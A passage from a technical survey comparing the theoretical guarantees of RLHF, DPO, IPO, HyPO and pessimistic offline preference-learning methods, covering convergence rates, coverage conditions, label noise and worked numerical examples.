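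They also conclude that DPO does better when n is large. At a fixed β, d_P/(βn) falls below √(d_R/n) once n exceeds d_P²/(β²·d_R), which is one million comparisons at β = 0.1. This comparison leaves out βK, which doesn't shrink for either method while β is fixed.

The second row of the table replaces exact optimisation with gradient steps, each computed over the whole dataset. For n = 100,000, (1 − 1/n)^t takes about 460,000 steps to fall to 0.01, and DPO's (1 − β/n)^t takes about 4.6 million at β = 0.1. Nika and colleagues state that setting β to order 1/√n doesn't affect the convergence rate. The decline remains exponential, but the number of steps needed grows from order n to order n^1.5.

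The proof for the reward model includes a doubtful step, a positive lower bound on the size of the gradient at every permitted parameter value. This bound can't hold at a minimum inside the permitted region, because the gradient is zero there. If the data vary in every feature direction, the loss is strongly convex, and standard results still give exponential convergence, but at a speed that depends on the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix instead of on 1/n.

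In the last row, ε is the largest error of the best linear approximation to the true reward, which more data can't remove. The theorem adds 2ε to RLHF's bound, so when ε = 0.05, the bound never falls below 0.1. DPO's bound instead adds the smaller of 2ε and a term of order βK′, where K′ is the KL divergence of the best log-linear policy from π*_β. Nika and colleagues infer that DPO can eliminate this additional error by reducing β as the dataset grows, if K′ stays bounded.

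This result depends mostly on that proviso. By the identity for the regularised gap, βK′ is the regularised gap of the best log-linear policy, which approaches that policy's plain gap as β approaches zero. Suppose the best response beats every other by at least 0.5 in reward, but no policy in the class gives it a probability above 90%. Every policy in the class then has a plain gap of at least 0.05, and K′ grows at least as fast as 0.05/β, so reducing β doesn't help. If the class contains π*_β, as Nika and colleagues assume at the start of this analysis, K′ is zero and there is no additional error to eliminate. DPO's advantage therefore comes from assuming that the policy class can represent the optimal policy but the reward class can't represent the true reward.

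Nika and colleagues extend the comparison to multi-step tasks in which each action leads to a predictable next state. The bounds keep their form, but d_P becomes the number of features needed to describe how often a policy visits each state and takes each action. They expect d_P to exceed d_R by more than it does for single responses, which would favour RLHF.

### Why the regularised gap can shrink faster

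An error in the fitted reward affects the two values differently. In a simple example, two responses have true rewards 1 and 0, the reference policy gives each probability 1/2, and β = 1. The regularised optimum gives the better response probability σ(1) = 0.731. The losses below are relative to this optimum.

| Fitted reward difference | Probability of the better response | Loss in plain value | Loss in regularised value |
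|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.731 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.711 | 0.020 | 0.0010 |
| 0.8 | 0.690 | 0.041 | 0.0042 |

Doubling the error in the fitted reward doubles the loss in plain value but quadruples the loss in regularised value, because π*_β maximises J_β and a small departure from it lowers J_β only to second order. Since the error shrinks like 1/√n, the loss in plain value also shrinks like 1/√n, while the loss in regularised value shrinks like 1/n.

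Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, prove a general version, in which the regularised gap is at most 1/β times the average squared error of the fitted reward. The average is over responses from an intermediate policy, the regularised optimum for a weighted average of the fitted and true rewards. They explain that earlier proofs added up the reward error on responses from π*_β and from π̂. This gives a bound proportional to the error itself, and so a rate of 1/√n.

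Nika and colleagues use the older approach for RLHF and a squared-error argument for DPO, and this choice of proof causes the difference in rates in their table. In their linear setting, both arguments work for both methods. RLHF's reward parameters have a squared error of order d_R/n, so its regularised gap is at most of order d_R/(βn). DPO's policy is the exact regularised optimum for its own implicit reward, so the older approach gives it a bound of order √(d_P/n), as long as the permitted policy parameters can grow like 1/β. For the same dimensions and dataset as before, again ignoring constants, the bounds on the regularised gap are as follows.

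| β | RLHF: √(d_R/n) | RLHF: d_R/(βn) | DPO: √(d_P/n) | DPO: d_P/(βn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.032 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.032 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.032 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

Both bounds for a method are valid, so the smaller one applies. At β = 0.01, DPO's bound is then 0.1 instead of the uninformative 1, so a low temperature is less of a problem for DPO than Nika and colleagues suggest. The crossover at one million comparisons also disappears. The two methods' bounds then differ only through d_R and d_P, which are equal if both models use the same features. This fits Shi and colleagues' finding that the two methods perform equally well when their model classes match.

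Nika and colleagues present √(d_R/n) as a lower bound for RLHF as well, which would seem to rule out the faster rate. They take it from Zhu and colleagues' minimax theorem and set the reference policy equal to the optimal policy. That theorem applies to methods that use only the data, but RLHF also uses the reference policy. Here it could return that policy unchanged and have no gap, so the example doesn't show that RLHF's gap must be this large.

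### How fast any method can be

Zhao, Ye and colleagues also prove a lower bound for preference data. For any method and any small enough target gap ε, some problem requires at least min(1/(βε), 1/ε²) comparisons, multiplied by an unspecified constant and the log of the size of the reward class. The faster rate, 1/(βε), applies when ε is below β.

Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short argument that explains both regimes. Suppose there are two responses, the reference policy gives each probability 1/2, and the difference in their rewards is either Δ or −Δ. A policy that does well in one case does badly in the other, and its regularised gaps in the two cases sum to at least

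2β·log cosh(Δ/(2β)).

With n comparisons, no method can reliably tell the cases apart when Δ is about 1/√n. If this Δ is much smaller than β, the sum is about Δ²/(4β), which is of order 1/(βn). If Δ is much larger than β, the sum is about Δ, or 1/√n. With Δ = 1/√n and β = 0.1, increasing n from 100 to 10,000 reduces the sum from 0.024 to 0.00025, about a hundredfold. With β = 0.001, the same increase reduces it from 0.099 to 0.0086, about tenfold.

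Liu's main theorem covers multi-step tasks with known rewards and unknown transitions between states, so it doesn't apply to learning from comparisons. If H is the effective number of steps and N is the number of samples for each state and action, the best achievable gap is of order min(√(H³/N), H³/(βN)), up to logarithms. In simulations with H = 40, the worst-case gap shrank first as 1/√N and then as 1/N, and it stayed within a factor of 3.6 of this formula as N rose from 100 to 30 million.

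To achieve the faster rate with preference data, Zhao, Ye and colleagues collect comparisons in two stages. They first compare responses from the reference policy, fit a reward model to these comparisons, and use it to derive an intermediate policy. They then collect labels on that policy's responses and refit the reward model to all the data. The first stage needs on the order of D²/β² comparisons, where D² measures coverage, and the second needs on the order of 1/(βε). Both counts also include a factor exponential in the largest reward, which the lower bound lacks. For a linear reward with 100 features, D² is at least about 100. With D² = 100, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the first stage needs ten times as many comparisons as the second. The second stage needs more than the first only when the target gap ε is below about 0.001.

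*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proves the same rate for a fixed dataset. Its method applies pessimism by subtracting an uncertainty estimate from the fitted reward before using the closed form, and the guarantee requires coverage of π*_β alone. The main analysis assumes that the learner observes noisy rewards, and the paper extends it to comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model.

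Penalties other than KL can also give the faster rate. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) obtains fast rates for any strongly convex penalty when new comparisons arrive during training. Its preference model is more general than Bradley-Terry, though it requires sufficiently diverse features.

### Choosing β as the data grow

A rate of 1/n for the regularised gap may seem to conflict with the plain gap, for which Zhao, Ji and colleagues put the requirement at 1/ε² samples or more. The conversion removes the conflict. Suppose a method's regularised gap is at most C/(βn), and the comparator's KL divergence from the reference is K. The plain gap is then at most

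C/(βn) + βK.

Raising β reduces the first term and increases the second. The sum is smallest at β = √(C/(Kn)), where the terms are equal and the total is 2√(CK/n). The following figures use C = 1,000 and K = 1.

| n | Regularised bound, β fixed at 0.1 | Plain bound, β fixed at 0.1 | Tuned β | Regularised bound, tuned β | Plain bound, tuned β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
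| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.063 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

At a fixed temperature, the regularised bound falls like 1/n, but the plain bound never goes below 0.1. Tuning the temperature makes both fall like 1/√n. Liu makes the same point about many-step tasks, where approximating the best unregularised policy means shrinking β in proportion to ε, which restores the 1/ε² requirement.

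The ideal β depends on K, which a developer doesn't know because K depends on the best policy. Setting β = √(C/n) doesn't require knowing K and gives a bound of (1 + K)·√(C/n). If K is 5 and n is 100,000, this bound is 0.6, compared with 0.45 for the ideal β.

The calculation also assumes that C stays fixed as β falls. In Zhao, Ji and colleagues' bound, C can grow, because it includes the coverage of π*_β, which moves further from the reference policy as β falls. For rewards between 0 and 1, the probability ratio between π*_β and the reference can be as large as e^(1/β), or about 22,000 at β = 0.1. For log-linear policies, the parameters of π*_β grow like 1/β, so a policy class with a fixed limit on its parameters excludes π*_β once β is small enough.

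Zhao, Ji and colleagues find that the sample requirement doesn't depend on coverage when the penalty is the chi-squared divergence. Their regularised gap subtracts that penalty, so it isn't comparable with the KL version until both are converted to plain gaps. For the chi-squared penalty, the conversion adds β·(C(π) − 1)/2, where C(π) is the comparator's coverage. If N is the size of the reward class, the regularised gap is of order log N/(βn), and tuning β gives a plain gap of order √(C(π)·log N/n). The conversion therefore reintroduces coverage, and the resulting bound depends on coverage, class size and n in the same way as Huang and colleagues' bound for χPO.

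*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) uses a third measure, temperature-zero regret, which is the plain gap of the greedy policy for the fitted reward, whatever temperature the developer used in training. Kang assumes that under every reward function in the class, the best response leads all others by at least a fixed margin. When the comparisons are between the reference policy's responses, the expected regret then falls exponentially in n, while the regularised gap of the policy trained on the same fitted reward falls like 1/n. The margin rules out the problems behind the 1/√n lower bound, in which two responses differ by only about 1/√n. The exponential rate depends on how much worse a reward function with the wrong top response must fit the data. Kang proves that this difference is positive but doesn't give its size, so a developer can't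 use the theorem to work out how many comparisons are enough.

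## Comparing what the preference data must cover

Preference data come from one distribution of responses, usually the reference policy's, while a guarantee concerns the responses of other policies. Coverage measures how much the error bound grows in moving from the first to the second. For a language model, this factor can be far larger than anything else in the bound, and it enters the guarantees for RLHF and DPO at the same step of the same proof.

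### The proof that most bounds share

The error in the fitted reward is Δ(y) = r⋆(y) − r̂(y), where r̂ is the reward model for RLHF and the implicit reward for DPO. Song and colleagues use the following argument for both methods.

The trained policy π̂ maximises the regularised objective under r̂, so π*_β scores no higher than π̂ on that objective. Replacing r̂ with r⋆ changes each policy's score by its average of Δ. Therefore

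J_β(π*_β) − J_β(π̂) ≤ E[Δ(y)] − E[Δ(y′)], with y drawn from π*_β and y′ from π̂.

The right side is the average of Δ(y) − Δ(y′) over pairs of responses, so an error that is the same for every response to a prompt cancels. The average is at most the root mean square of these differences.

Training makes this difference small only on pairs from the reference policy. Let ε be the mean of (Δ(y) − Δ(y′))² over two independent draws from π_ref. If neither π*_β nor π̂ gives any response more than C times its reference probability, each pair is at most C² times as likely under those two policies as in the data. The regularised gap is therefore at most C·√ε. With n comparisons and a finite class of N reward functions, ε is at most of order κ²·log(N/δ)/n, where κ depends on the range of the rewards.

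The steps lose different amounts. In the example with responses A, B and C and β = 1, suppose the fitted rewards are 2, 1 and 0.5 instead of 2, 1 and 0.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Actual regularised gap | 0.013 |
| Difference between the two average errors | 0.025 |
| Root mean square over pairs from π*_β and π̂ | 0.226 |
| C·√ε, with C = 2 for these two policies | 0.67 |
| C·√ε, with C = 3 for all policies | 1.0 |

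Here every response is common, so changing the distribution only triples the bound. If C were 1,000, that step would contribute the largest factor in the bound. A small change to the proof reduces this factor from C to √(2C), or from 1,000 to about 45. The change is to subtract the mean of Δ under π_ref and bound the two policies' average errors separately. The bound then has the same square-root dependence on coverage as χPO's.

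The proof requires the data to cover both the comparator and the trained policy π̂. The comparator is fixed in advance, but nobody knows before training where π̂ will put its probability. Coverage conditions differ mainly in how they deal with this uncertainty.

### Why strong preferences are expensive to measure

The factor κ comes from converting preference probabilities into rewards. Votes on a pair of responses estimate the probability σ(z), where z is the difference in reward. To turn a small error in that probability into an error in z, one divides by the slope of σ, which is

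σ′(z) = 1/(2 + e^z + e^(−z)).

κ is the inverse of the smallest slope the rewards allow, so it is 2 + e^R + e^(−R) when R is the largest possible difference. The last column below uses the standard large-sample formula for the variance, 1/(n·σ′(z)).

| Reward difference | Rate at which labellers prefer the better response | Inverse slope | Votes needed to estimate the difference to within 0.1 (one standard error) |
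|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 | 400 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 9.5 | 950 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 2.2 million |

The number of votes needed for a single pair grows like e^R, while the number of comparisons in the general bound grows like κ², or e^(2R). The general bound grows faster partly because it is loose. It doesn't account for the observed frequency varying less from sample to sample when preferences are nearly unanimous. It also applies the smallest slope to every pair, although most pairs in a dataset may be much closer in reward.

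Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025) write in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* that the exponential factor appears in nearly all existing results on learning from preferences. They attribute its absence from one earlier bound by Mandal and colleagues to an error in the proof. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the factor affects both RLHF and DPO because they fit reward differences through the same logistic function.

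### Which policies the data must cover

Song and colleagues assume that the data come from π_ref and define coverage by the largest ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over all prompts and responses. Global coverage requires this ratio to be bounded for every policy. KL-ball coverage requires this only for policies whose KL divergence from π_ref is below a given radius. Single-policy coverage requires it for one comparator policy, and its coefficient can be either the largest ratio or the average ratio C(π).

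Suppose β = 1 and the reference policy assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.399 and 0.001 to three responses with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The conditions then have these coefficients.

| Condition | Policies covered | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Global | All | 1,000 |
| KL ball of radius 1 | All within the radius | 221 |
| Single policy, largest ratio | π*_β | 1.34 |
| Single policy, average ratio | π*_β | 1.17 |

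The order is the same whenever the comparator lies inside the ball. The global coefficient is one divided by the smallest reference probability, because some policy gives the rarest response with probability one.

The KL ball excludes less than one might expect. Song and colleagues note that its coefficient is always finite but can be exponentially large. It is also never far below the global coefficient, C_glo, when every response has some reference probability. A policy can move a share s/log C_glo of its probability to the rarest response at a KL cost of at most s, so a ball of radius s has a coefficient of at least

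C_glo·s/log C_glo, for s up to log C_glo.

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows more than 10⁴⁶⁹ possible 100-token responses, so the least likely one has a probability below 10⁻⁴⁶⁹. The global coefficient is then above 10⁴⁶⁹ and the coefficient for a ball of radius 10 is above 10⁴⁶⁶, which makes any bound containing either number useless.

### Coverage through shared features

Ratios of probabilities treat every response as unrelated to the others. If rewards are linear in known features φ(y), comparisons between some responses also give information about the rest. The feature-based coefficient therefore compares squared errors. For a comparator π_c it is the largest value, over all weight vectors w, of

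E_c[(w·(φ(y) − φ(y′)))²] / E_data[(w·(φ(y) − φ(y′)))²].

In the numerator, y comes from π_c and y′ from a reference policy, while in the denominator both come from the policy that produced the data. Zhou and colleagues call this quantity the relative condition number. When the reference policy produced the data, this number never exceeds the comparator's largest probability ratio, and it can be finite even when that ratio is infinite.

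Song and colleagues give an example with three responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃, whose features are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). The data contain only y₁ and y₂. The feature difference between y₂ and y₃ is the same as that between y₁ and y₂, so learning how much better y₂ is than y₁ also determines how much better y₃ is than y₂. Suppose y₁ and y₂ appear equally often in the data, and this data distribution is also the reference in the numerator of the feature-based coefficient. A policy that always answers y₃ then has a coefficient of 5, but its probability ratio is infinite.

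The example is meant to show DPO correctly raising the probability of the best response, y₃, which is not in the data, while lowering the probabilities of the two responses that are. As printed, the reward weights of 10 and 1 make y₃ the worst response. Swapping the weights gives rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10, and the example then works.

A simulation by Song and colleagues supports this idea. It used 100 responses with 16 features each, and 10,000 comparisons among the first 50. Both DPO and an online method with a reward model raised the probability of the best response, which was not in the data, while the probability of the preferred responses in the data fell. In a second simulation, without features, DPO received comparisons among only half of 500 responses. It raised the average probability of the other half, although it had no information about their rewards. The probability of preferred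 responses can therefore fall both when a model generalises correctly and when it drifts towards arbitrary text.

### Where DPO and IPO can fail

Song and colleagues prove that DPO has no guarantee in regularised value without global coverage. This holds even if the implicit reward matches the true reward, including the constant for each prompt, with a small mean squared error over responses from π_ref. That assumption is stronger than comparisons can justify, because they don't determine the constant.

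The counterexample has three responses, and π_ref produces only y₁ and y₂. The optimal policy π*_β therefore never produces y₃. A policy whose implicit rewards for y₁ and y₂ are both 0.1 too low has a squared error of 0.01. Because the implicit reward is β times a log-ratio, this policy gives each of these responses e^(−0.1/β) times its optimal probability. At β = 1 this factor is 0.905, and the remaining 9.5% of the probability goes to y₃. The policy's KL divergence from π_ref is then infinite, so its regularised value is minus infinity.

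Under the generous assumption, the failure is milder in plain value, since moving 9.5% of the probability to y₃ lowers the value by at most 9.5% of the reward range. But real comparisons determine only differences between rewards, so DPO's loss doesn't change when the probabilities of y₁ and y₂ shrink by the same factor. A policy that gives y₃ a probability of 99% and keeps π*_β's odds between y₁ and y₂ has the same DPO loss as π*_β, yet its value can be lower by almost the whole reward range.

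The same construction works for IPO. Its loss fixes the odds between y₁ and y₂ but doesn't constrain the probability of y₃, even with unlimited data and an exact minimiser. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' uniqueness theorem for IPO can therefore hold here only among policies that never produce y₃. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) similarly argues that the fixed dataset used in DPO is unlikely to cover enough responses for the most capable models.

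Global coverage is also sufficient. If the largest ratio for any policy is C_glo, the shared proof bounds DPO's regularised gap by a constant times C_glo·√ε. For RLHF, Song and colleagues need only KL-ball coverage. They assume that every fitted reward lies between −R′ and R′, which keeps the trained policy within a KL divergence of 2R′/β from the reference. The shared proof then applies with that ball's coefficient. Raheja and Pochhi's survey and *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) both summarise the result without this required limit on the fitted reward.

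### When the reference probability is tiny instead of zero

A language model computes token probabilities with a softmax, which gives every string some probability. The infinite KL divergence in the counterexample therefore can't occur exactly. Suppose π_ref gives y₃ a probability of 10⁻⁹ instead of zero, and the trained policy still gives it 9.5%. Its contribution to the KL divergence is

0.0952 × log(0.0952/10⁻⁹) ≈ 1.75 nats,

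where a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm. The regularised gap is then about 1.7. Global coverage now holds, but with a coefficient of at least 10⁹, so for ε = 0.01 the bound C_glo·√ε is 100 million.

A finite dataset is unlikely to reveal the error. A million comparisons contain two million sampled responses, so the chance that y₃ appears even once is about 0.2%. The error also barely changes the mean squared error, because y₃ has a weight of only 10⁻⁹.

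The temperature β also matters because the probability that moves to y₃ is 1 − e^(−0.1/β). The table lists y₃'s contribution to the penalty in J_β, which is β times the KL divergence.

| Reference probability of y₃ | Penalty at β = 1 (9.5% on y₃) | Penalty at β = 0.1 (63% on y₃) |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 1.75 | 1.28 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 21.7 | 14.5 |
| 0 | infinite | infinite |

The penalty grows only with the logarithm of the reference probability, so for language models, Song and colleagues' impossibility result becomes a large but finite loss. This is still a worst case, because the loss function permits such a policy, but whether training produces it depends on the optimiser and how the network generalises.

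### What separates RLHF from DPO here

The two results make different assumptions about responses outside the data. RLHF's fitted reward is bounded everywhere, while DPO's implicit reward is unbounded wherever π_ref is close to zero. Song and colleagues concede that a reward model with unbounded output would make RLHF fail in the same way. They defend the difference on practical grounds, arguing that developers routinely clip or normalise a reward model's output during reinforcement learning, but no natural class of policies has log-ratios that stay bounded at every response.

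DPO provably gets the same bound as RLHF if it is restricted to policies inside the same KL ball. The separation between the two methods therefore depends on limiting how far the trained policy can move from the reference policy, and a separate reward model is one way to impose that limit.

The closed form limits RLHF's policy more tightly than the KL ball does. If fitted rewards have a range of 1, RLHF's exact optimum can raise a response's probability above the reference policy's by a factor of at most e^(1/β), the same limit that applies to π*_β. At β = 0.1, a response with a reference probability of 10⁻⁹ therefore gets a probability of at most 0.000022, even if the reward model wrongly ranks it first. The same response gets 63% in the DPO counterexample. Using e^(1/β) as C in the shared proof also gives a bound that doesn't depend on the reference policy's rarest strings.

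This protection disappears at low temperatures. At β = 0.04 the limit is about 7×10¹⁰, and if the reward model wrongly gives that response a reward of 1 and every other response 0, RLHF puts 98.6% of its probability on it. The argument also requires the policy stage to find the exact optimum, which PPO doesn't guarantee. The same limit of e^(1/β) applies to DPO if the implicit rewards of every policy in the class span at most 1.

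Song and colleagues leave open whether RLHF needs KL-ball coverage. They conjecture that coverage of π*_β alone isn't enough, because a KL ball still allows large probability ratios. Pessimistic methods need only single-policy coverage, but the one Song and colleagues cite is not computationally tractable.

### HyPO

DPO's loss controls the KL divergence only on the data, so Song and colleagues propose adding a KL penalty. Their method, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), minimises DPO's loss plus λ times KL(π ‖ π_ref). At each step it computes the DPO loss on a batch of comparisons, samples new responses from the current policy, and uses them to estimate the gradient of the KL penalty. HyPO needs neither labels for the new responses nor a reward model.

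They tested it on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with human-written summaries and human comparisons between summaries. They fine-tuned two Pythia models with three random seeds each and used GPT-4 to judge the summaries of 600 posts. The figures are means, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% (2.5) | 44.9 (1.3) |
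| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% (2.4) | 27.1 (2.3) |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% (0.4) | 69.0 (3.1) |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% (1.9) | 49.0 (4.2) |

The KL divergence fell, as the theory predicts, by 40% for the smaller model and 29% for the larger one. The gain in win rate is clear for the larger model but only about two standard errors for the smaller one. HyPO also stayed closer to the reference than DPO did when training continued for five epochs on the same data.

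HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO achieved in earlier work. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that coverage may not explain all of RLHF's advantage, and suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better. HyPO was also slower to train than DPO, taking four to five hours on TL;DR compared with one to two.

A second experiment trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general chat. HyPO achieved a length-controlled win rate of 30.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 28.4% for DPO and 26.0% for the original model. HyPO also had a penalty on response length in this experiment, so the improvement may not come from the KL term. Training with HyPO took 18 hours, compared with three for DPO.

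### Loss curvature and coverage together

Song and colleagues treat each loss separately. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) proves one theorem for a family of losses that includes DPO, IPO and variants that replace π_ref in the log-ratios with another base policy. The target policy, π*, is the one whose margins minimise the expected loss on every pair. For DPO with Bradley-Terry preferences and π_ref as the base policy, π* equals π*_β.

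Let L be the trained policy's excess loss, c the curvature of the loss, and C a coverage coefficient for π* alone, based on squared reward errors. The bound is

KL(π* ‖ π̂) ≤ √(L/c) + √(C·L/c) + (e^R/2)·C·L/c,

where R/4 limits the size of every log-probability. The proof resembles the shared one. Curvature converts the excess loss into an error in reward differences on the data, and coverage transfers that error to π*.

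For the logistic loss, the curvature at a reward difference z is σ′(z), which shrinks exponentially as z grows. Its inverse is also the reason strong preferences take many comparisons to measure. IPO's squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, so its bound avoids this part of the exponential dependence, but it needs preference probabilities that are linear in reward differences. With true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 under the Bradley-Terry model, the squared loss has a target margin of 0.462 for A over B and for B over C, but 0.762 for A over C. No policy can match all three, because matching the first two would make the margin for A over C 0.924. Agarwal and colleagues extend the theorem to policies that match their targets approximately.

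The theorem seems to contradict Song and colleagues because it requires coverage of only one policy. Two facts explain this. First, if no log-probability exceeds R/4 in absolute value and the data come from the base policy, global coverage already holds with a coefficient of at most e^(R/4). Second, for strings of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, R must be above 4,300, which makes the factor e^R too large to be useful.

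Agarwal and colleagues also measure a different quantity, KL(π*_β ‖ π̂), which puts the target policy first. The regularised gap is β·KL(π̂ ‖ π*_β), with the trained policy first. In the three-response counterexample at β = 1, their divergence is only 0.1, although the regularised gap is infinite. By Pinsker's inequality, the plain gap relative to π* is at most the reward range times √(KL/2), where KL is their divergence, or 22% of the range when that divergence is 0.1.

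The rate is also slow. The paper gives L as typically of order 1/√n, so the leading term shrinks like n^(−1/4), and halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons.

Their experiment on TL;DR used a 770-million-parameter T5 model, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge. Summaries from models trained with the logistic loss improved until about 2,000 steps and then became much worse. Summaries from models trained with the squared loss reached their best quality after a similar number of steps and mostly kept it. With the squared loss, using π_ref as the base policy was consistently better than using a uniform policy.

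| Loss, with π_ref as the base policy | Average size of the margin at the end | Reported curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO), β = 0.1 | 73.2 | 0.00066 |
| Squared (IPO), β = 0.5 | 4.7 | 2.0 |

Agarwal and colleagues use these margins as estimates of R. The factor e^R is then about 6×10³¹ for DPO and 108 for IPO, so the bound ranks the two losses correctly. The reported curvatures are with respect to β times the margin, but the theorem uses curvatures with respect to the margin itself. Multiplying by β² to convert them gives 0.0000066 for DPO and 0.5 for IPO, an even larger difference.

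These numbers come from the trained models, so they can be used to explain the collapse only after it has happened. Agarwal and colleagues also tested no β above 1, while in Tang and colleagues' experiment most losses other than the squared ones did best with β near 10. A higher β might have prevented some of DPO's collapse.

### Private and corrupted labels

Zhou and colleagues analyse RLHF and DPO together when labels are noisy. They assume linear rewards and log-linear policies, which turns both methods into logistic regression, as in Nika and colleagues' analysis.

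Let d be the number of features, B a limit on the size of the optimal policy's parameters, and C_φ the feature-based coverage coefficient. With constants and logarithms omitted, their bounds on the plain gap for clean labels are as follows.

| | Pessimistic RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Bound | √(d·C_φ(π_c)) · κ · √(d/n) | B·√(max C_φ) · κ · √(d/n) |
| Policies covered | The comparator | Every policy in the class |
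| Comparator | Any policy π_c | π*_β |

Two kinds of noise change these bounds. One is added to protect privacy. Each label stays the same with probability q and flips otherwise, so no one can be sure what a labeller chose. The flips multiply the average difference between votes for and against a response by 2q − 1. The estimator corrects for this by dividing by 2q − 1, which also enlarges the random error. At q = 0.75 the error doubles, so the same accuracy takes four times as many comparisons.

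In the second case, an adversary changes a fraction α of the labels. This adds a term proportional to κ·√α to the bound, which doesn't shrink with more data. If the adversary acts after the privacy step, the correction enlarges this term by the same factor of 1/(2q − 1). If the adversary acts before the privacy step, the bound doesn't include this extra factor. Zhou and colleagues suspect that a better proof could reduce the extra factor to its square root in the general case.

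The analysis also shows how much a rate can depend on the proof. An earlier bound for a DPO variant that corrects for randomly flipped labels shrank like n^(−1/4), while Zhou and colleagues prove a rate of 1/√n for the same algorithm with log-linear policies.

They describe the coverage coefficient as the only key difference between RLHF and DPO, provided B is about √d. But the policy's parameters grow as β falls, and another form of their DPO bound replaces B with the largest implicit reward divided by β. If that reward is 1, the factor is 10 at β = 0.1 and 100 at β = 0.01, while RLHF's √d stays at 10 for 100 features. The comparators also differ, and measuring DPO against the policy with the highest plain value adds as much as βK, where K is that policy's KL divergence from the reference.

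RLHF's guarantee in this analysis requires only single-policy coverage because the algorithm is pessimistic, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. Their version of RLHF has no KL penalty, and without pessimism, its greedy policy has a guarantee only if the data vary in every feature direction. That condition limits the feature-based coefficient of every policy, so the guarantee then also requires all-policy coverage.

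## Comparing methods designed for poorly covered data

A pessimistic method trains a policy that is provably almost as good as any policy that the data cover well, even if the data contain little information about most other policies. However, such a policy is difficult to compute when it is a language model.

### Why covering one policy is enough

Suppose a method has an estimate Ĵ(π) of every policy's value and a limit w(π) on the error of that estimate. Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so these values are relative to a fixed baseline policy. A greedy method maximises Ĵ(π), while a pessimistic method maximises Ĵ(π) − w(π), the lowest value consistent with the data. For the pessimistic policy π̂ and any comparator π_c,

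J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − w(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π_c) − w(π_c) ≥ J(π_c) − 2w(π_c).

The gap is at most 2w(π_c), which does not depend on the uncertainty about π̂. For a greedy method, the same steps give a bound of w(π_c) + w(π̂), which is small only if the data cover both π_c and π̂.

For example, suppose one policy has an estimated value of 0.70 with an error of at most 0.05, and another has an estimate of 0.90 with an error of at most 0.40. The greedy method picks the second policy, whose true value may be only 0.50. The pessimistic method compares the lowest possible values, 0.65 and 0.50, and picks the first.

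### Linear rewards

When rewards are linear in d known features, w(π) has a formula. Zhu and colleagues fit the reward weights by maximum likelihood and draw an ellipsoid around them that contains the true weights with high probability. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions where the data contain many feature differences and wide elsewhere. The lowest value of a policy over the ellipsoid is its estimated value minus

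(radius of the ellipsoid) × ‖E_π[φ(y)] − v‖,

where the norm divides each direction by its spread in the data.

The baseline vector v is subtracted from each response's features. Suppose the data compare only two responses, with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first feature never differs, so the data can't determine its weight, and with v = 0 the uncertainty about both responses is unlimited. Setting v to (1, 0) removes this shared feature, which doesn't affect which response is better. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

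They also prove a minimax lower bound of order Λ·√(d/n), where Λ is an upper limit on the comparator's coverage coefficient. The pessimistic policy's upper bound has the same form but is multiplied by κ, the inverse slope of the logistic function. They call the method optimal up to constants, counting κ as a constant.

The ellipsoid can describe the set of plausible rewards because the features are fixed. If the whole network is trainable, there is no such formula, and Zhu and colleagues concede that their algorithm may not be directly implementable. They suggest that the usual penalty for leaving the reference policy can be used instead. Later results show that the KL version of that penalty is too weak.

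### General reward classes

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) replaces the ellipsoid with a set that can be defined for any class of reward functions. The set contains every reward function in the class whose log-likelihood on the data is within a fixed margin of the best. The method then looks for the policy whose value relative to a baseline is highest under the least favourable reward function in the set.

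With probability at least 1 − δ, the plain gap is at most of order

κ·√(C_r²·log(N/δ)/n),

where N measures the size of the reward class and C_r measures coverage of the comparator alone. If the baseline is one of the distributions that produced the data, C_r² is at most the comparator's largest probability ratio. When the comparator is the baseline itself, C_r is zero, so the trained policy is at least as good as the baseline. For linear rewards, the theorem recovers Zhu and colleagues' result up to logarithms.

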